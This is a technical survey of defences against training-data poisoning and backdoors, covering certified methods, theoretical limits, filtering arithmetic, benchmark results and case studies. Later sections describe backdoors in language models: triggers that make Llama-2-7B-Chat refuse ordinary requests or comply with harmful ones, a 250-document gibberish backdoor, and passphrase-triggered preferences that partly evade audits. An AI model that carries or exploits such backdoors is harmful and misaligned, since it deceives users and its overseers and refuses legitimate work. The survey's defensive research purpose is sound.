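A decision tree does have a training stage, and one example can change the tree's first split. The obvious way to certify a prediction is to retrain the tree on every training set the attacker might have started from, but the number of these sets grows quickly. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) gives an example with 13 training points. If an attacker contributed up to two of them, the defender would have to train 92 trees. With 1,000 points and up to ten contributed by the attacker, there are about 10²³ possible training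 sets.

Their tool, Antidote (unrelated to the network-traffic detector of the same name), works with ranges instead. In the small example, the tree tests whether the feature is at most 10. Seven white points and two black ones pass, so the tree classifies a new point with the value 5 as white, with a probability of 7/9, or 78%. If the attacker added two of these nine points, the probability without them would range from 5/7, or 71%, if both were white, to 100% if both were black. The whole range is above 50%, and the same test remains a best choice whichever two points the defender removes, so the prediction is certified.

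In a deeper tree, poisoning can change which question is best. Antidote keeps every question that might have been chosen and follows all of them, but only along the path the input takes. The ranges can include results that no real attack could produce, so the tool sometimes fails to certify a safe prediction. It also covers only attackers who add examples.

Drews and colleagues tested decision trees up to four levels deep on data sets of 120 to 13,007 examples. On MNIST-1-7, the set of ones and sevens, a two-level tree was 97.6% accurate. Antidote certified the tree's predictions for 38 of 100 test images against 64 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of the training set, taking about 800 seconds per image on average. For one image, it certified the prediction against 192 poisoned examples.

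The time needed grows quickly with the depth of the tree. On a simplified black-and-white version of the images, with up to 64 poisoned examples, the more precise of the tool's two methods took an average of 0.5 seconds for two levels, 32 seconds for three and 933 seconds for four. The researchers chose decision trees partly because random forests and XGBoost are built from them, but those models combine many trees, which are often deeper.

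### Networks trained by gradient descent

In a neural network, every training example can affect every parameter. A poisoned example in the first batch changes the parameters, which changes the gradients of all the clean examples that follow. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, follow these effects by replacing each parameter with an interval that contains every value it could have reached under any permitted attack:

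1. Start with each parameter at its known initial value.
2. For each example in the next batch, calculate the range of gradients that the current intervals allow.
3. Find the highest and lowest average gradient the attacker could produce by replacing up to n examples in the batch.
4. Move both ends of each interval accordingly, and repeat until training ends.
5. Certify a prediction if every combination of parameters within the final intervals gives the same label.

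Step 3 is impossible if one example can have an unlimited gradient, so the defender clips each component to between −κ and κ, much as in differentially private training. Suppose κ is 1, the attacker can replace one example, and a batch of five examples has gradients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for some parameter. The clean average is 0.4. Replacing the 0.2 with 1 raises it to 0.56, and replacing the 0.6 with −1 lowers it to 0.08. With a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter that started at 1 ends up between 0.944 and 0.992. In the next batch the gradients are ranges too, so the interval usually widens again.

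The intervals are wider than any real attack requires because the calculation assumes the worst replacement for each parameter separately, but an attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. It also assumes the attacker can poison n examples in every batch. Useful certificates therefore tend to need large batches and short training. They hold only for a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the data.

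The method typically less than doubles training time. On MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues obtained certificates in a few seconds, but found partition voting stronger at every number of flips they tested. They gave the time for voting with 3,000 models as about 20 hours. Levine and Feizi's figures for their labels-only version work out to about eight hours, excluding the time to train the shared network.

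The larger networks in these tests had completed most of their training before the certified stage began. One classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. The researchers trained it on clean data, then fine-tuned only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans that included a new disease. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, its certified accuracy stayed above its accuracy before fine-tuning. Another network predicted steering angles from video, and the researchers retrained only its final, fully connected layers. The certificates cover poison in the fine-tuning data, but not in the data used to train the earlier layers.

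#### Calculating the exact worst case

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loose intervals by writing the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some of the variables are whole numbers, such as 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. If a solver finds a solution and proves it is the best, the defender has both the most damaging attack and an exact limit on the damage.

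So far this works only for very small models. All the experiments used a single linear layer, so the models were linear regressions and support vector machines, though trained with gradients. The training sets had between 80 and 320 examples. On Halfmoons, an artificial set of 100 points, the solver proved its answer exact within an hour only with fewer than six flipped labels. With more flips, it still gave a valid limit, but not necessarily the exact one. Interval methods certified nothing on these data sets, partly because they need larger batches than such small sets allow.

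An experiment in *Abstract Gradient Training* shows the trade-off between speed and precision. The model had ten parameters and 128 training points, one of which might have a flipped label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds, and the widths of its final intervals added up to 339.7. Solving the exact problem took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3.

The table lists the largest or clearest result for each approach. The tasks and the attackers' powers differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

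| Approach | What learns from the suspect data | Training examples | Poison covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Jia and colleagues) | Nothing; the rule stores the examples | 60,000 | 1,000 added, removed or altered | Certified accuracy 40.8 points above partition voting |
| Antidote (Drews and colleagues) | Decision tree with two levels | 13,007 | 64 added | 38 of 100 test images certified |
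| Partition voting (Levine and Feizi) | 50 neural networks | 50,000 | 9 added or removed | Half of test images certified and correct |
| Abstract gradient training | Last layer of a small neural network | Batches of 6,000 | About 600 wrong labels per batch | Certified accuracy no lower than before fine-tuning |
| Mixed-integer programming | One linear layer | 100 | 5 wrong labels | Exact worst case |

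For nearest neighbours and shallow trees, the defender can see which training examples decide a prediction, so the proof is essentially a count of those examples. This is not possible for a network that learns its own features. The defender can instead treat the network as a black box that casts one vote in an ensemble, which reduces accuracy, or trace how poisoned data could affect its training, which gives only loose bounds. Both methods work better when most of the network is fixed in advance, but the part that still learns is then close to a non-neural model.

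### Limits on any defence

Better methods could narrow these gaps, but some poison is beyond any algorithm that has only the training set to work with. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved the classic result in 1988. If an attacker controls each training example with probability η, there are learning tasks on which no learner can guarantee an error rate below about

η / (1 − η)

With η = 10%, this is 0.1/0.9, or 11.1%.

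Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 messages, of which an attacker sent 100. The other 900 include 100 copies of a newsletter, correctly labelled "legitimate". The attacker sends 100 more copies labelled "spam". Now suppose the newsletter really is spam and the attacker sent the copies labelled "legitimate". The training set is identical in both cases, so a learner will produce the same filter, and in one of the two cases that filter will misclassify the newsletter, which is 11.1% of the honest mail. Choosing a label at random for each copy would only halve the error on average.

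Collecting more data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same. It does help to have information from outside the training set, such as a trusted copy of the newsletter or a record that all the "spam" copies came from one account.

The limit describes the worst-case task, and many real tasks are easier. It equals the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, so poison equal to 30% of the clean data gives a limit of 30%. But with that much poison on MNIST-1-7, Steinhardt and colleagues' limit was only 7% when the filter knew the true class centroids.

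Attacks on rare kinds of input need much less poison. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) considers data made up of many distinct groups, such as stop signs photographed at night or in snow. It assumes a learner that decides how to treat each group from that group's examples alone. If n examples fall into g groups, an attacker who adds at most n/g examples can succeed more than half the time in changing what such a learner produces. With 10,000 examples in 100 groups, 100 poisoned examples are enough, because the smallest group has at most 100 clean ones to outweigh them. More varied data has more groups, so an attack on a dataset of the same size needs fewer poisoned examples.

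The result does not apply to a learner that uses evidence from other groups, for example by recognising the shape of a stop sign in any weather. It also assumes no human help, and the paper suggests that a varied, carefully labelled validation set could reveal such an attack.

Certificates are likely to be weakest for the same rare inputs. If only 100 training photographs show stop signs in snow and the defender splits the data into 1,000 parts, at least 900 of the models will be trained without any of those photographs. The models' votes on such a sign may be divided, which leaves a small certificate or none. This would barely affect the overall certified accuracy on a test set with few snowy photographs, so a defender who relies on certificates should also calculate certified accuracy separately for the groups that matter most.

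## What each class of defence costs and assumes

Voting ensembles give up some accuracy for a guarantee, while defences that lose less accuracy rely on stronger assumptions about what the attacker will do. The accuracy figures in the table come mostly from CIFAR-10, so they are only a rough guide to other tasks.

| Class | Access needed | Assumption about the attacker | Computing cost | Clean accuracy lost | Guarantee |
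|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin control | Control of collection or storage | Tampers with data after someone has approved it, and cannot forge the records | Very low | Usually none, though strict hash checks can discard many harmless files | Shows that a file is unchanged, not that it was clean |
| Filtering | Training data; often a trained network or a trusted clean set | Uses poison that looks unusual, alone or as a group | From one quick pass to thousands of training runs | Usually small on average, larger for rare examples | Rare, and only under assumptions about the clean data |
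| Non-neural robust fitting | Training data and control of training; sometimes an estimate of ε | Controls a minority of the data and uses poison that the model fits badly | Low: several refits of a small model | Usually small, but the defence can do harm if poison lies close to clean data | Often, as a limit on average error |
| Neural robust training | Training data and control of training | Uses triggers that the network learns quickly, or poison like the kind the defender simulates | From almost nothing to about 20 times ordinary training | About 1 to 6 percentage points, and over 20 with differential privacy | From differential privacy, but weak against many poisoned examples |
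| Repair | Parameters; usually a small clean set | Uses a small trigger, or neurons that clean inputs do not need | From minutes to weeks | From almost none to nearly all | None for ordinary networks |
| Voting | Training data and control of training | Poisons no more than a stated number of examples | Many models to train and run | About 20 points, but little if only the labels are suspect | Yes, for each prediction |

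The effects of defences on accuracy and running time are hard to compare because researchers often don't report them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Only about 48% of those from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported the model's accuracy on clean data, and few gave running times.

### Filtering a million documents

Suppose a defender has one million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The filter removes 225 poisoned documents and leaves 25. It also removes 1% of the 999,750 clean documents, or about 10,000. About one in 45 of the removed documents is poisoned, and checking them all by hand at a minute each would take about 170 hours.

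If n_p is the number of poisoned documents and n_c the number of clean ones, then

poisoned documents left = n_p · (1 − TPR)

poisoned share left = n_p · (1 − TPR) / [n_p · (1 − TPR) + n_c · (1 − FPR)]

Here the share falls from 0.025% to 0.0025%, so the filter reduces both the count and the share about tenfold.

Some attacks depend on the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 and failed with 100. A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents and 1% of clean ones would leave 25 of those 250, which should be too few. But an attacker who can get 2,500 documents into the data will still have 250 after filtering, and adding clean documents will not dilute their effect. As the data grows, filtering also deletes more clean documents for every poisoned one it catches. With 250 poisoned documents among a billion, the filter would still leave 25,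 but it would delete ten million clean documents, or about 44,000 for every poisoned one it caught.

Other attacks depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. A defender can weaken such an attack by adding clean data, and 250 poisoned documents in a million would probably do nothing. If 40% of the million documents were poisoned, the filter would reduce the share to 6.3%. But the filters tested in *Phantom Transfer* barely separated poison from clean data. A filter that removed 5% of the poison and 4% of the clean documents would only reduce the share from 40% to 39.7%.

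The arithmetic treats all poisoned examples as equally harmful, which they may not be. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) compared each training image's activations at several depths of a pretrained network with the average for each class. They removed images that resembled a class other than the one on their label. The poisoned images that this filter missed had no effect on the trained model. But if an attacker designs poison to pass the filter, the images it misses could be the most harmful ones.

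### Tests under common conditions

De Gaspari and colleagues say earlier defences have four common failings: they do not generalise to other attacks, fail against stronger attacks, reduce accuracy, or stop working when the attacker can poison a lot of data or change it heavily. Benchmarks that run many methods under the same conditions show how much results depend on the test.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that four attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time under conditions close to those of the original papers. When the victim model's training included random flips and crops, as most image training does, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. A defence can therefore appear to stop an attack that routine training would have weakened anyway.

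They then ran six attacks in standard settings with 1% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the victim retrained only the last layer of a network the attacker knew. That fell to 8.5% when the attacker did not know the network, and to 2.3% when the victim trained from scratch. Gradient matching was the strongest attack on networks trained from scratch, at 26%. The poison fraction was not a reliable measure of an attack's strength either, because changing the size of the data set while keeping the fraction at 1% changed the success rates, with no consistent trend.

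Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, tested 16 defences against 12 attacks, using four data sets, four network designs and poison fractions from 0.1% to 10%. They made 11,492 evaluations and gave each defence a score:

score = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.935. The formula gives a percentage point of accuracy the same weight as a percentage point of attack success, which will not suit every defender.

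Adversarial neuron pruning, which deletes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights, did very well on three of the four data sets but much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did poorly on all four.

More poison sometimes made an attack easier to remove. In one test of anti-backdoor learning, all 500 images that the method isolated were poisoned when the poison fraction was 10%, but none were at 5%. Fine-tuning on clean data also removed some backdoors more successfully at 10% than at 5%. A defence that passes a test with heavy poisoning may therefore fail against an attacker who uses less poison.

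In a newer comparison, Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences against five attacks. The successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing. The best defences on the two smaller data sets, MNIST and CIFAR-100, were neural attention distillation and PDB, which plants the defender's own backdoor to override the attacker's. Both failed on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. Only Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the training data, kept attack success there at 1% or less and accuracy at 66% to 80%.

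Yet on CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced accuracy to single digits against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The ImageNet test was also easier in one respect, because the researchers could not poison enough images to reach the intended fraction for Narcissus. More than 73% of the defences in their review had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, so most published successes may not carry over to other datasets.

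*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven defences on the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some backdoors made the model refuse ordinary requests, and others, called jailbreaks, made it comply with harmful ones. One defence, a language-model judge that screened prompts, struggled to detect the refusal backdoors. The table shows the average success rate of five attacks against the other six defences.

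| Defence | Refusal backdoors | Jailbreak backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Quantisation (storing the parameters less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Different decoding settings | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW (fine-tuning for consistency between layers) | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen (replacing suspicious words during generation) | 0.1% | 42.2% |

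The paper's comparison lists 96.1% for jailbreaks without a defence, but its jailbreak figures duplicate the paper's results for a different task. The 84.2% comes from the main jailbreak results, and only CleanGen made a clear difference relative to that baseline. CleanGen also needs a second language model that the same attacker has not poisoned.

### Rare but legitimate data

An average false-positive rate can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a lender has records of 100,000 loans, 2,000 of them to recent immigrants with short credit histories. A filter wrongly removes 1% of the other borrowers' records and 20% of the immigrants', because theirs look unusual. The overall false-positive rate is only 1.4%, but the group has lost 400 records and its share of the data has fallen from 2% to 1.6%. If the lender draws its test set from the filtered data, the test set will also contain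 too few of these borrowers, for whom the model is now less accurate.

Losing rare examples matters because a model may have no other way to learn about the cases they represent. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that when data contains many unusual cases that each appear only once or twice, a model must memorise some training labels to get close to the lowest possible error. Differential privacy creates a similar problem without deleting anything, because it limits each example's influence, and a small group's pattern can then be lost in the noise.

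Direct evidence about minority groups is scarce. The measures that Abad and colleagues describe cover overall accuracy, attack success, detection and running time, but not differences between groups in the data. A defender can calculate the false-positive rate for each group and have a person review the flagged records from small groups. Loosening the filter for a small group would be risky, because an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples to change how a model treats it.

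### Combining defences

Using two filters helps most if they miss different examples. If each catches 90% of the poison and their errors are independent, only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents will remain, but the filters will discard about 20,000 clean documents instead of 10,000. If both filters miss the same 25, the second removes no extra poison. Cinà and colleagues describe an attack that makes the trigger less detectable inside the network and so defeats activation clustering, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. Using all three together would give a defender little protection against it.

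One defence can also weaken the signal that another relies on. Suppose an attacker poisons 5,000 of 50,000 images and a filter removes half of the poisoned ones. Poisoned images then make up 5.3% of the remaining data, close to the level at which anti-backdoor learning isolated only clean images in the *BackdoorBench* test. The network would then unlearn clean images and keep the backdoor.

Data augmentation may cause a similar conflict. Wu and colleagues found that networks did not always fit images with a small patch faster than clean ones, possibly because random crops had cut off the patch, but the backdoor still worked. However, anti-backdoor learning gave good results in its original experiments, which also used random crops, so the problem may be limited to very small triggers.

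A filter can also invalidate a voting certificate. The proof for partition voting requires each example to affect only one model. If the defender first filters the whole training set by distance from the class average, a single poisoned example can shift that average, change which clean examples the filter removes, and so affect many models. Splitting the data first and filtering each part separately avoids this.

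Repairing a backdoor may interfere with a language model's safety training. Li and colleagues found that the repair method CROW increased the success rate of one jailbreak backdoor from 82.8% to 89.1%. They suspect that fine-tuning had weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they did not test this explanation. Developers should therefore repeat the safety tests after any repair.

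Few researchers have directly studied combinations of defences. Fewer than 5% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed worked at more than one stage of training. Poison forensics is a promising addition to a filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as tracing an attack discovered after deployment back to the training examples responsible, which gives the developer another chance to remove poison that the filter missed.

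### A linear spam filter retrained daily

Suppose a mail provider retrains a linear spam filter every night on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. Anyone can poison this data by sending email. But the model takes little time to train and the provider records each message's sender, so the provider can use most defences except those that examine a neural network's activations.

The simplest measure is to limit how many training messages can come from one sender. Robust fitting with Sever is also feasible for the provider, even though it retrains the model several times. RONI is feasible for a sample of messages, but it would miss an attack aimed at one expected email.

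Voting is practical too, because a large provider has enough mail to train hundreds of linear filters well. If the provider assigns messages to the models by sender, each sender can influence only one model, and the certificate holds up to a given number of malicious senders instead of malicious messages. This gives good protection against a few compromised accounts, but less against a spammer with thousands of addresses.

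Daily retraining also allows slow attacks. Suppose the provider accepts any new model whose error on a trusted test set is at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the previous day's. An attacker could raise the error by 6 points in 30 days without failing a check. Comparing each new model with a trusted older one would reveal the total increase. The provider could then go back to the older model, delete the suspect messages and retrain.

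### A boosted-tree credit model

A lender that uses boosted trees to predict defaults has better control over its data. The records come from applications, credit agencies and the lender's own accounts. Applicants can falsify some features, but they can get the label "repaid" only by repaying a loan. A dishonest employee or a compromised supplier could do more damage. Origin control is therefore the most useful defence. The lender can restrict who edits records, require suppliers to sign their files and check labels against actual payments.

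Most defences for neural networks do not work on tree models, because trees have no learned representations to cluster and no gradients for reconstructing a trigger. Outlier filters work on tables, but they may remove unusual borrowers' records and miss clean-label poison. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have used clean-label poison to attack gradient-boosted malware detectors. The lender can use larger leaves and a logistic loss, although there is little evidence that these stop a deliberate attack. It can also search the trees for splits that isolate a rare value and lead to approval. If it finds poison, retraining is quick enough that it does not need to repair the model.

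Voting works with any learner, but loan defaults may be too rare for it to perform well. If 3% of 100,000 loans default and the lender trains 50 models on separate parts of the data, each model will learn from about 60 defaults. With ten models, each would learn from about 300, but their certificates could cover at most five changes. BagFlip, another certified method that Vassilev and colleagues list, also works with any model. It adds noise to the inputs as well as the training data, so the lender would have to base each decision on randomly altered copies of the application.

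### A language model fine-tuned on outside data

A developer who fine-tunes a language model on downloaded examples can inspect them but may know little about where they came from. The base model may also be poisoned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that attackers can poison a language model during pretraining, instruction tuning or training on human feedback. Clean fine-tuning data does not protect against a backdoor from an earlier stage.

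Before training, the developer can verify hashes, remove examples with visible poison and paraphrase the rest. Limiting each supplier's share of the data should help against attacks like *Phantom Transfer*, but it will not stop an attack that needs only a few hundred examples. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen some poison, so the developer should also test a model trained on the final mixture.

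A developer who controls the training can plant their own triggers and train the model to ignore them, as Kim and Lee did. If they also have the parameters, they can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. A developer who uses an online fine-tuning service can do neither and has to rely on cleaning the data and testing the model's answers.

Voting is the least practical option because it would take hundreds of models, and two models rarely give the same long answer word for word, which makes their votes hard to count. Auditing the finished model is more feasible but less certain. In *Phantom Transfer*, audits sometimes detected that a model had been poisoned, but they did worse when the planted preference appeared only after a passphrase.
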